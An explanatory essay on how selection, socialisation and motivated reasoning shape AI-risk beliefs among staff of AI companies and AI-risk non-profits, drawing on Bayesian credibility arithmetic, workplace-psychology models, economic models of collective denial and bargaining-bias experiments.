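# How Staff Beliefs About AI Risk Are Shaped by Selection and Motivated Reasoning

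## The question, the organisations and the terms

Many people who work on advanced artificial intelligence believe that it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Staff at some of the companies that build it hold this belief, and several non-profits exist to warn of the danger. People disagree about why the belief is so common in these organisations. The evidence may have persuaded the staff, or the organisations may have hired people who already agreed and lost those who disagreed. Pay, status and loyalty may also shape what staff conclude.

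The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

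Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, notes that people have often dismissed such predictions as marketing, or as a bid for regulation that suits the biggest firms. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has spread a myth about its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. Recruitment offers another explanation, which doesn't assume that staff are cynical or deluded. Dnews, in the Greek explainer *Πώς θα μπορούσε η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να μας αφανίσει;*, points out that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both started with the mission of developing AI in a way that avoids catastrophe, and that this mission drew in many employees who share the outlook.

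### Sincerity, accuracy and credibility

The dispute conflates three questions: whether the staff mean what they say, whether they are right, and how much anyone else should learn from hearing them say it.

Sincerity is a match between what a person or organisation says and believes. Accuracy is a match between a belief and the facts. Credibility is how much an outsider should change their own view on hearing a statement. These qualities often occur separately. A woman who puts her savings into her own restaurant sincerely believes it will last, but her belief is a poor guide to whether it will. A tyre dealer who warns that worn tyres take longer to stop on a wet road is right, even though he wants to sell tyres.

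Some of the critics, including Ball and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, do not question anyone's sincerity. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026) reports that Marcus takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. His objection is about accuracy, and its merit does not depend on whether Anthropic's employees are sincere. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to the risk estimates themselves, whatever the motives of the people who give them. *At a glance*, an index of their essays, lists one from 2024 under the claim that probabilities of AI existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy.

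Credibility has a standard formula, which comes from the theory of probability:

odds after hearing = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose an outsider thinks a claim about AI has a 10% chance of being true, then hears a speaker make it. If the speaker had a 90% chance of making the claim if it were true and an 80% chance if it were false, the outsider's estimate should rise to about 11%. If the second figure were 20%, the estimate should rise to about 33%.

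The speaker's honesty enters the formula only indirectly. Dishonesty matters because a dishonest speaker will make the claim whether or not it is true, but an honest speaker can do the same. If an employer hired her because she already held the view, and she would have kept it whatever she saw at work, her statement adds very little to what an outsider could have guessed from her job title. So when Coxon and Hubinger insist that the staff believe it, they may be right and still leave most of the outsider's problem unsolved.

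Outsiders who want to check whether someone is sincere look for a costly signal, an act that reveals a belief because someone who did not hold it would not make the sacrifice. The usual example is giving up valuable shares to speak freely. Such an act can be strong evidence that the person is sincere, but it does not show that the belief is true, since people have made large sacrifices for all sorts of false beliefs.

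### Two kinds of organisation

An AI-risk non-profit is an organisation that mainly studies or warns of catastrophic risk from AI and does not sell AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a clear example. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), MIRI's Aaron Scher said that if humanity builds superintelligence (AI far smarter than all humans) with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong".

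A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is one that builds the most capable AI systems. Some of these companies also warn about the risks of those systems.

A non-profit's financial incentives affect its message more than any one employee's choice of career. A non-profit such as MIRI depends on donors who take the risk seriously, and if its leaders announced that the danger was slight, they would have little left to raise funds for. But a researcher with the right technical skills could often earn more at a company that builds AI than at a charity that wants AI development to stop. Money is therefore a poor explanation of why she joined the charity, though the good opinion of her colleagues might help to explain why she never changed her mind.

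An AI company gains from building AI, but it is much less clear what it gains from warning about the risks. Anthropic was preparing in September for a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, and by mid-November the commentator Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that the day of the listing had come. Warnings may impress investors, attract worried and talented recruits, or bring about rules that hurt smaller rivals, but they may also bring about rules that hurt the company itself. After Coxon's posts, David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's listing must be paused until someone could investigate the claims, as The Next Web reported, and members of Congress pointed to bills that would restrict or halt advanced AI development. If Zvi is right,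 the listing went ahead and the threat came to nothing in the short run, though nobody at the company could have counted on that in September.

The most convenient belief for someone who builds AI for a living may be that the risk is large, rather than small, and that their own employer is the safest developer. Coxon described his former colleagues at Anthropic in roughly this way, saying they expect nobody else to act responsibly and so feel they must build advanced AI first. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible rivals, according to TheWrap. If self-interest distorts anyone's reasoning at such a company, it seems more likely to distort their reasons for racing than their views on extinction.

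People also move between the two kinds of organisation. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit for alignment research, later headed safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, and in September 2026 joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Because of moves like these, a charity and a company that agree may not have reached their views independently.

### Four routes to a shared belief

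Colleagues can come to agree about AI risk in four ways, which differ in when a person forms the belief.

People usually attribute their own beliefs to evidence, meaning an argument or observation that changed their mind. Christiano said in September that he now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and he gave recent progress in AI as the reason. If evidence is shaping staff beliefs, their estimates of risk should fall as well as rise when the facts change, and people outside the organisation who can see the same facts should change their estimates at about the same time.

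Selection is any process that changes the mix of beliefs in a group by changing who is in it, without changing anyone's mind. Under selection, people already held their beliefs before they took the job. Employers select when they choose among applicants. Self-selection occurs when people choose to apply, stay, leave or answer a survey. Attrition, the departure of staff, also changes the mix when those who disagree leave more often.

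Socialisation is change in a person's beliefs through training, colleagues and workplace norms. If it explains a belief, the person adopted that belief after taking the job, and one would expect the belief to strengthen with years of service.

Motivated reasoning is reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing, which distinguishes it from lying. A belief formed this way should appear or harden once a person has something to gain from it, and soften when the gain is gone. The gain need not be a salary. A student whose friends all worry about AI has something to gain from agreeing with them years before anyone pays her.

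The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to the record of an October 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and others what to do about the risk from superintelligence. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. This is good evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to sell shares in his company. It is consistent with evidence having originally caused his belief, and it fits selection very well, since he went on to start a company around that worry and hire people who shared it. It is little help in judging whether thirteen years of colleagues and a large fortune have since changed the belief, or the conclusions he draws from it.

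Selection makes agreement among staff uninformative, but it doesn't make their shared belief wrong, so pointing it out is not an accusation. For example, almost everyone who works in a vaccination clinic believed in vaccines before applying.

A single observation often fits all four routes. Marks also wrote that, in general, more senior employees of AI developers are more worried. They may see more of the evidence, or they may have spent longer among worried colleagues. Unworried people may have left or missed promotion. Or senior people may find it flattering to think that their work affects the fate of the world. We can't tell from his remark alone which explanation is right. We would need to know what the same people believed when they were hired.

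Surveys have the same problem. Researchers who compare occupations sometimes find an affiliation effect, meaning that specialists in the same field who work for different kinds of employer judge risk differently. Selection, socialisation, motivated reasoning or differences in the evidence employers give their staff could each produce this effect. Surveys are also subject to nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who respond hold different views from those who don't. If people who worry about AI are more likely to complete a questionnaire about AI risk, the average risk estimate will be too high even if every respondent is honest.

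### The charge of bias runs both ways

Until recently, writers who brought up motives in this debate were often accusing the sceptics. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, set out an early version of this argument in the institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018). He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. His model for the latter was the tobacco industry, whose representatives promoted the idea from the 1950s that the science on smoking and cancer was unresolved, so that governments would delay regulation. They aimed this message at officials and the public, not at scientists.

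Baum thought doubt about superintelligence could well be used in the same way. Large corporations were developing AI and could lose money from regulation. They could draw on plenty of existing honest doubt, which would be hard to dispel because nobody could test a superintelligent machine that did not exist. He saw a separate motive among academics. Earlier generations of AI researchers had lost their funding after failing to keep grand promises, so their successors had reason to play down any talk of superintelligence that might set off another cycle.

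In 2018 he found only hints of politicised scepticism. He saw no advertising campaigns, few personal attacks, and mostly civil argument in journals. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right. He also saw that companies might instead voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is less restrained in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He lists what an AI developer stands to lose by admitting that the product may be unsafe: career, reputation, funding and stock options. He quotes Upton Sinclair's line about how hard it is to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He argues that developers fear a small concession will lead to costly safety requirements, then to a moratorium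 or a ban. He also cites ordinary biases, such as the tendency to think bad outcomes happen to other people, and Baum's suggestion that people reject the prospect of machines outdoing humans because it threatens their self-esteem.

The conflict of interest he describes is real, but he treats the dispute as mostly settled before he diagnoses the losing side. He defines denial of AI risk as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, by which he largely means the consensus of the AI safety community, and he sets aside most other AI researchers as the wrong sort of expert. But people tend to enter AI safety because they think AI is dangerous. Selection would therefore produce agreement among them, so their agreement cannot be the standard for judging other people's bias. He does concede that evidence about future superintelligence is weaker than evidence about existing systems, and that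 doubt about it should be called scepticism rather than denial. Hubinger and Marks also complicated his account in September 2026, when they spoke up under their own names while their company was about to go public. If stock options kept people from seeing the danger, staff in that position should have been the last to speak up.

By then critics were making the opposite accusation, that people in AI had motives to exaggerate the danger. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports three motives named by Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI: talk of the end of the world is good publicity, it persuades investors that the technology must be powerful, and it helps firms that have spent billions on training their models to get governments to block free ones. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that insiders who warn of extinction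 are also claiming supreme importance for their own work. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the milder claim that the warnings can also serve as a sales pitch, which would be true even if everyone giving them were sincere.

Alexander calls the stories about corporate plots clearly false. The dates he cites are good evidence against the strong version, in which executives invented a fear they do not feel. They are weaker evidence against the milder version, because an executive could have held the fear since 2013 and found a use for it in 2026.

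People who dismiss the risk also have interests at stake. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and worries more about a few firms controlling what everyone reads. According to Alexander, he also runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Amjad Masad, who told Mint that the "intelligence explosion" is less real than Anthropic's people think, heads Replit, a firm that uses Anthropic's models to help its customers write code. Either man may be right, but their interests give an outsider a reason to discount their reassurance, just as MIRI's need for donors is a reason to discount its alarm. These interests aren't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

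Asking experts with nothing at stake might avoid these problems, but Baum doubted that there were many. He observed that outside experts mostly judged the risks of tobacco, whereas the people who know AI best are the ones building it. Alexander relies on academics with no company ties, whom he finds just as worried as the insiders. Their views are better evidence than those of anyone with company shares, but on Baum's account they still have their field's funding and reputation to protect, which should push them towards playing down the danger.

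## Theory: how a workforce comes to agree about risk

### Selection in three steps

Benjamin Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model, well known in workplace psychology, explains why colleagues resemble one another without assuming that anyone is persuaded. Schneider set it out in 1987, in a presidential address to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. As Jackson and Chung explain in *The People Make the Place Complicated* (2008), the model has three steps. People apply to organisations whose members seem to be like them, the organisation hires the applicants who are most like its present staff, and misfits who get in anyway tend to leave. A more uniform staff then does the next round of hiring. Schneider used "selection" only for the hiring step, but in the wider sense all three steps are selection.

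A hypothetical example shows how far this can go. An organisation that warns of AI risk receives 1,000 applications, 20% of them from people who are highly concerned about the risk. It hires 60% of the concerned applicants, perhaps because they give better answers when asked why they want the job, and 10% of the rest. That makes 120 concerned recruits and 80 others. Each year afterwards, 5% of the concerned staff and 20% of the others leave.

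| Years after hiring | Concerned staff remaining | Other staff remaining | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 1 | 114 | 64 | 64% |
| 3 | 103 | 41 | 72% |
| 5 | 93 | 26 | 78% |
| 10 | 72 | 9 | 89% |

After five years, about 78% of the remaining staff are highly concerned, compared with 20% of applicants, even though none of the staff have changed their minds since applying. Hiring had a larger effect than departures. It multiplied the odds of high concern by six, while five years of departures multiplied them by about 2.4. The 20% could itself result from selection. If only 5% of people with the right skills are highly concerned, then people's choices about where to apply had already multiplied the odds by nearly five.

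If the organisation takes in a similar group every year, someone who surveys it once will find that 60% of new staff and 78% of five-year veterans are highly concerned, which is the same pattern socialisation would produce.

Psychologists have mostly tested Schneider's model on personality, with mixed results. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher had subjects choose between job offers from two organisations. Subjects who chose differently also differed in their need for achievement, but in none of the other needs measured, which is weak support for attraction. On attrition, *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports no relationship between similarity of personality and departures. However, most such studies collected data at only one point in time, while the model describes change over time. Oh, Han and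 colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, measured personality in several waves. They found that staff became more alike, to varying degrees, and that hiring contributed more to this than attraction or attrition did.

Beliefs about AI may sort people more strongly than personality does, because job-seekers can easily look up MIRI's views on superintelligence but not how extraverted a firm's staff are. But organisations also have reasons to hire people who differ. Jackson and Chung point to evidence that varied teams can be more innovative, and an AI company needs lawyers, accountants and chip engineers whatever they think about extinction. They also warn that researchers can mistake the effects of occupation for those of personality. Worried people become alignment researchers, so an organisation full of alignment researchers will have many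 worried staff even if its managers never consider applicants' worries.

### How honest errors add up to a biased group

The example so far does not show whether the concerned applicants are right. Selection can also make a group wrong on average even if no member is biased.

Suppose that everyone in a large field honestly tries to estimate the risk from AI, and that their errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so the field is right on average. The most worried tenth then go to work for organisations that warn of the risk. On average, the people in these organisations overestimate the risk by about 1.75 standard deviations, though none of them has reasoned any worse than the people who stayed away.

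How much this matters depends on how widely people differ. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 2%, and an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a person's odds by three. A typical member of the most worried tenth will then put the chance at about 12%, and a typical member of the least worried tenth at about 0.3%. If these two groups take different jobs, they could argue for years and suspect each other of bad faith, even though their estimates differ only because of their errors.

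The example assumes that only worry decides who joins, but people also care about salary, location and whether the work is interesting. If the correlation between worry and whatever decides who joins is 0.5, the average error halves, and a typical recruit's estimate is about 5%. The calculation also assumes that the worried have no better information than anyone else. If they worry because they have studied the subject for longer, some of their apparent error reflects better knowledge.

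The same arithmetic applies to people who build AI, with the sign reversed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who can each take a step that affects everybody. They all want what is best for everybody, and each acts if they estimate the step's value to be above zero, so the step can happen because one person overestimates its value. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia before 1859, and Thomas Austin, the grazier who did, thought that a few could do little harm.

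If the true value of the step is V and there are N people with independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − F(−V)^N

F(−V) is the chance that one person's error is too small to make the value look positive. Suppose the step is harmful, with V one standard deviation below zero. The chance that one person acting alone goes ahead is 16%. The chance that at least one person does is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with the familiar result that the average estimate becomes more accurate as a group grows. The highest estimate gets further from the truth, and in these situations that estimate decides what happens.

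If a dozen groups could build a dangerous AI system, those that build it will tend to be those that underestimate the danger, even if none of them is greedy. But this effect, known as the unilateralist's curse, selects people by how much net value they see in going ahead, not only by how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can still go ahead if he overestimates how much good his own company does.

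Bostrom and colleagues propose a correction that a person can make alone. Before acting, she should ask what the step is probably worth, assuming she is the most optimistic of everyone who could take it. In one version of their model, when two people could act, each should do so only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. A recruit to a charity that warns of AI could make the same correction by asking what it means that most people in her field looked at the evidence and didn't join.

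Critics object to the policy that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, which is to defer more to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit the historical record does not clearly support it. That may well be a good reason to let people act alone, but it does not affect the statistics of who acts. The assumption of independent errors is a bigger weakness in the case of AI. The founders of AI companies have read many of the same papers and have often worked together, so the errors of ten companies are not ten independent draws from the bell curve.

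### Two models of convenient belief

Selection can lead a workforce to agree about risk even if nobody fools themselves. Economists have also built models in which people do fool themselves and have something like a good reason to.

George Akerlof and William Dickens published a theory about workers in dangerous industries in 1982. According to a summary by the Foundation for Economic Education, higher wages draw people into a hazardous job. They find it uncomfortable to keep thinking of the job as hazardous, so they come to believe it is safe. They then fail to buy safety equipment when they could.

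The trade-off is between peace of mind now and good decisions later. Suppose new safety equipment costs $200 a year and prevents accidents that would cost a worker $500 a year on average. A worker who has talked himself into feeling safe won't buy it, and so loses $300 a year on average. If being free of fear is worth more than that to him, he is better off with the false belief. Akerlof and Dickens use this trade-off to argue for safety laws, because a law that makes him use the equipment protects him from injury and lets him keep his peace of mind.

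Real workers don't seem as deluded as this suggests. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites Viscusi's earlier finding that workers in riskier industries perceived more risk, and that those who perceived it received higher pay for it. This pattern would not appear if workers denied the risks entirely, but it could appear if they only understated them, since workers might underestimate every danger by half and still rank the industries correctly.

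The model implies that staff at AI companies will come to think AI is safer than it is. It does not easily explain employees who say that AI may kill everyone, unless a different belief eases their discomfort, such as that their own team is making things better. At a charity that warns about AI, the same discomfort would push staff to overestimate the risk, because a programmer who gave up half her salary to work there would find it painful to conclude that the risk was small.

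Akerlof and Dickens's worker deceives himself alone. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asked when such self-deception spreads among colleagues. In his model everyone in a firm works on a joint project, and each person's payoff is:

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

The project's productivity, θ, is either high (θH) or low (θL), and people initially believe it is high with probability q. A share 1 − α of each person's fortunes depends on colleagues. Then bad news arrives, and everybody sees it. Each person can accept it and stop work, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away wastes effort, but it lets the person keep enjoying the prospect of success.

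Whether an employee accepts bad news depends on how colleagues' optimism would affect that employee if the news were true. In some firms, the optimism would help or at least do no harm. In Bénabou's example, bank staff go on issuing plain mortgages in a mild recession. The loans still do the bank some good, so staff who deny the bad news make the situation less bad and easier for others to accept, which limits how far denial spreads.

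In other firms, to carry on in the bad case is ruinous. If traders are piling up toxic assets, each colleague who ignores the warnings makes the coming losses bigger. The truth then becomes more painful to look at, and so more tempting to avoid. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. Given the right appetite for hope, such a firm can settle into either shared realism or shared denial, provided that:

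(1 − q) × (θH − θL) < (1 − α) × (−θL)

The left side measures how attractive it is to believe the good news regardless of what colleagues do. The right side measures the damage that deluded colleagues cause. If a project is worth 2 when good and −1 when bad, and has a 90% chance at the outset of being good, the left side is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. Both cultures are therefore possible once more than 30% of each person's payoff depends on the others. Two firms could then see the same evidence and hire the same sort of people, and one could face the news while the other didn't.

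In this model, beliefs also spread from managers to workers. A manager's denial can lead to workers losing their jobs, while a worker's denial does the manager little harm, so workers have much more reason to adopt the manager's view than the manager has to adopt theirs. Bénabou mentions a rival explanation by Van den Steen, in which bosses with a strong vision attract employees who already share it and no one's beliefs change. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right just from seeing that the staff agree with the chief executive.

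As evidence that insiders sincerely hold such beliefs, Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of the American housing bubble. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They would hardly have bought then if they had privately known that a crash was coming.

Bénabou thinks collective denial is most likely where a new and complex technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and where people can't easily leave. Frontier AI is clearly such a technology. Staff at frontier AI companies can move to another employer more easily than most people, but changing jobs wouldn't protect them from extinction. Bénabou makes the same point about global warming, where everyone is affected by what others do and no individual can do much about it. He also finds that when people's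 fates depend heavily on each other, worse news can push a previously realistic group into denial.

All of this concerns people who ignore bad news. In the standard model, nobody wants to replace good news with bad. Bénabou mentions that people who enjoy pleasant surprises and hate disappointment might become pessimists to protect themselves, but he considers this less relevant in practice. The model is therefore much better suited to examining the claim that AI companies play down danger than the claim that AI-risk non-profits exaggerate it.

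Adapting the theory to a non-profit would mean treating "the danger is small" as the bad news, because it would make everyone's work pointless. Whether denial then spread would depend on how colleagues who kept campaigning affected an employee who had privately changed her mind. Denial would limit itself if their campaigning helped her by keeping donations coming, but it would spread if the campaigning damaged the organisation's reputation and so hurt everyone there later.

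### Can responsible people make up an irresponsible company?

In Bénabou's model, a company gets into trouble because its staff are wrong. Kovarik (2025), in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, argues that a company could risk everyone's lives even if nearly all its employees would rather it didn't.

He starts with a firm that cares only about money and can choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no benefit otherwise, and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. To this firm, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so it prefers a 10% chance of losing everything to a certain loss of 20%. An employee who expects to die if the world is destroyed would choose to lose the market share.

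Kovarik then lists ways the company might go ahead with its gamble anyway. It might hire people who happen to think the risk is far below 10% and so sincerely support the plan. It might get rid of anyone who objects. An employee who expects a more compliant person to replace her gains nothing by refusing, so she goes along with the plan unless she can coordinate with her colleagues. The company might also divide the facts that reveal the danger among teams that rarely talk. None of this requires bad intent, since firms that drift into such habits may do better than firms that don't. Kovarik offers the list only as proof that such a company could exist, and says he doesn't know which of these mechanisms matter in practice.

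The hiring mechanism seems sound to me as arithmetic, since it is selection on error again, but it doesn't quite deliver what he promises.

 Employees who underestimate the risk don't reject the gamble. They would reject it if they knew the true figure, which is a weaker claim.

The replacement argument applies to employees who know the true figure, but it is strongest for selfish ones. An employee might be willing to pay $1 million to remove a 10% chance of her own death, and stand to lose $500,000 if she lost her job. On self-interest alone, she should object only if she has a more than 50% chance of changing the decision. If she valued the lives of 1,000 other people as highly as her own, a chance of about 1 in 2,000 would be enough. Kovarik concedes that a company loses time and skill when it replaces people, so her chance of making some difference is not zero. A responsible employee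 who stays silent must therefore also believe something else, such as that she can do more good from inside the company.

A commenter on the essay thought that the fear of a worse company taking over, which Coxon described at Anthropic, was at least as important as anything on Kovarik's list. The commenter didn't dismiss the reasoning, but found it worrying that people at so many AI companies trust their own employer more than its rivals, when they can't all be working for the most responsible one.

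An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao also replied, and his guesses support some of the mechanisms better than others. He called selective hiring "very real", but he mostly described self-selection, in which many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI and those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. He doubted that the separation of teams made much difference to who worries, and could think of only one person who had arguably lost a job for acting on such worries. He also guessed that most of his colleagues don't take extinction from AI seriously, because most people see their work as just a job. This is one man's impression of one company, but if he is right, many employees never have an objection to suppress.

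### How much agreement among screened staff is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. A well-informed person with no tie to any organisation would endorse that claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If the outsider hears one such person endorse it, then by Bayes' rule her odds quadruple, which raises her estimate from 20% to 50%.

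Ten employees of an AI-risk organisation then endorse the claim too. They are just as well informed, but their employer was 100 times as likely to hire someone who endorsed the claim as someone who rejected it. If the claim is true, 99.75% of the staff will endorse it, and if it is false, about 96% still will. Each endorsement therefore multiplies the outsider's odds that the claim is true by only 1.04. All ten together multiply them by about 1.4, which raises her confidence from 50% to 59%. Endorsements from ten independent, unscreened people would have made her almost certain.

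Only severe screening has this effect. With the six-to-one preference from the hiring example, each endorsement would multiply the outsider's odds by 1.6, and ten independent endorsements would multiply them by about 110. But colleagues who read the same papers and discuss them together are not independent. If all ten took their view from a single argument, they count as roughly one endorsement, and the outsider's confidence rises from 50% to only 62%.

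When screening is severe, she learns more from dissent. In a staff of 1,000, she should expect two or three dissenters if the claim is true and about 38 if it is false, provided they feel free to speak. Staff can also tell her things that don't depend on their opinions, such as what an unreleased model did in a test, and she can check some of those without trusting anyone's judgement.

### When charges of bias cancel out

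When someone accuses people worried about AI risk of bias, the usual reply is that unworried people have motives too. Some object that if anyone can invent motives for any side, explanations based on motives explain nothing and everyone should drop them.

This is right when the charge is only that someone has a motive. A critic who knows only that both sides have something to gain can't tell from that which side is correct. But dropping both charges does not restore either side's credibility. If both sides would say the same things regardless of the facts, an outsider should give less weight to what each side says and judge the arguments themselves.

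Selection can also produce errors that cancel exactly. In the earlier example, the most worried tenth said 12% and the least worried tenth said 0.3%, when the true figure was 2%. An outsider who converted both estimates to odds and took their geometric mean would get 2%. The errors cancel only because the two groups were equally extreme.

Selection can bias both the people who leave a field and the people who stay, but usually not by the same amount. When a forecaster becomes very worried about AI and leaves to work on AI safety, the remaining forecasters are less worried on average. If the most worried tenth of a field leave, they overestimate the risk by about 1.75 standard deviations, while those who stay underestimate it by only about 0.2, a ninth as much. If the true risk is 2%, those who left would typically say 12% and those who stayed would say 1.6%. Likewise, a small group of unusually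 optimistic developers would be much more biased than the field they came from.

A charge of bias is also useful when some evidence could count against it. For example, the charge that pay explains an employee's worry fails if the worry came before the job. A critic who says that Hubinger's warnings are meant to sell Anthropic's shares should be able to say what Hubinger would have done if he were sincere. If the critic would also have read silence as a way to protect the share price, the charge fits whatever Hubinger does, and an outsider can ignore it.

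## Experiments on motivated reasoning

In the models of Akerlof and Dickens and of Bénabou, people come to believe what suits them. Psychologists and economists have tested whether real people do this, usually by giving them a reason to prefer one answer and checking whether their answers shift towards it.

### Wanting a conclusion is not enough

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people accept a conclusion they want only if they can put together a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. Their bias affects how they gather material for that case. A student who wants to think she will do well at university remembers her successes more readily than her failures, and may work out a theory of why someone with her personality is bound to succeed. She doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

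If Kunda is right, a strong wish has little effect on what people believe unless they can find reasons to support it. An engineer who wants a bridge to be safe will struggle to believe that it is after seeing cracks in it. But someone who wants superintelligence to be deadly or harmless can find well-qualified people arguing for either view, and no event has settled the question. Evidence therefore constrains motivated reasoning unusually little on this subject, whichever answer a person prefers.

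Kunda also reviewed experiments in which subjects had no reason to want anything except the right answer. Subjects who were told that they would have to justify their judgements to other people generally thought harder and relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, however, this worked only if subjects were told before they saw the evidence, and made no difference if they were told between seeing it and giving their judgement. Careful thought could also make judgements worse. In another of Tetlock's experiments, subjects who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant information.

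The timing of a request for impartiality matters to anyone who wants an honest estimate of the risk from an AI organisation's staff. If an employer asks people who have worked there for three years for an impartial view, they have already seen most of the evidence.

### Taking a side

A well-known series of experiments uses a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two subjects, one playing each party, read the same 27 pages of case materials. A judge who read the same materials awarded the motorcyclist $30,560, but the subjects don't know the figure. Each subject guesses it and gets a small reward for a close guess. The two then have half an hour to agree on a settlement, and they pay legal fees for every five minutes that pass without one. If they don't settle in that time, the judge's figure applies.

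Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues varied when subjects learned which side they were on. In the version published in 1995, which Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, some subjects learned their role before they read the case, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Both groups had the same facts and interests by the time they negotiated, but 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of the rest. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of the series, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Subjects who had already read the case neutrally seem to have found it hard to reread it as a partisan would.

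Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, replicated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles before reading, but the difference was much smaller. When Hippel and Hoeppner combined the old and new data in a Bayesian analysis, most of the weight shifted to the hypothesis of no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous.

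Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias. They randomly assigned 98 MBA students to play the motorcyclist or the driver, and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Among the other pairs, the motorcyclist's guess at the judge's award exceeded the driver's by an average of $21,783, more than two-thirds of the actual award. Among pairs who had listed their weaknesses, the gap was $4,676, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

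The exercise's instructions told students that disputants are often surprised by a worse ruling than they expected, so some students may simply have responded to that warning. But in earlier work the researchers told disputants about the bias without asking them to list anything, and this changed neither their guesses nor their rate of settlement. Those disputants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune. People on both sides of the argument about AI risk know about motivated reasoning and regularly accuse each other of it, but on this evidence, knowing about it is unlikely to have protected them.

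### A role can bend belief in under an hour

The subjects in the lawsuit experiments would gain or lose from the verdict. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied advocates, who argue for somebody else. Law students at two leading American schools held mock Supreme Court arguments of an insider-trading case in groups of three. Spamann randomly assigned one student in each group to represent the government, one to represent the defendant and one to be the judge. After the argument, the students predicted anonymously how the real court would rule.

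Spamann's data covered 391 students. About 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. In most semesters, students had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier. Spamann reminded some students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who got the reminder and 31 among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

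In one semester students had their roles for five days, and the gap was no larger. Spamann did not assign the extra time at random, so the comparison is weak, but it does not support the idea that a role shifts beliefs a little further every day. If roles did that, staff who had spent ten years arguing that AI is dangerous would be impossible to persuade otherwise.

A 30-point gap also doesn't mean that everyone is biased. As Spamann points out, it would appear if 70% of students were unaffected by their role and the rest sided with their client. At most one of the two groups can be right on average, and the gap doesn't show which one, if either.

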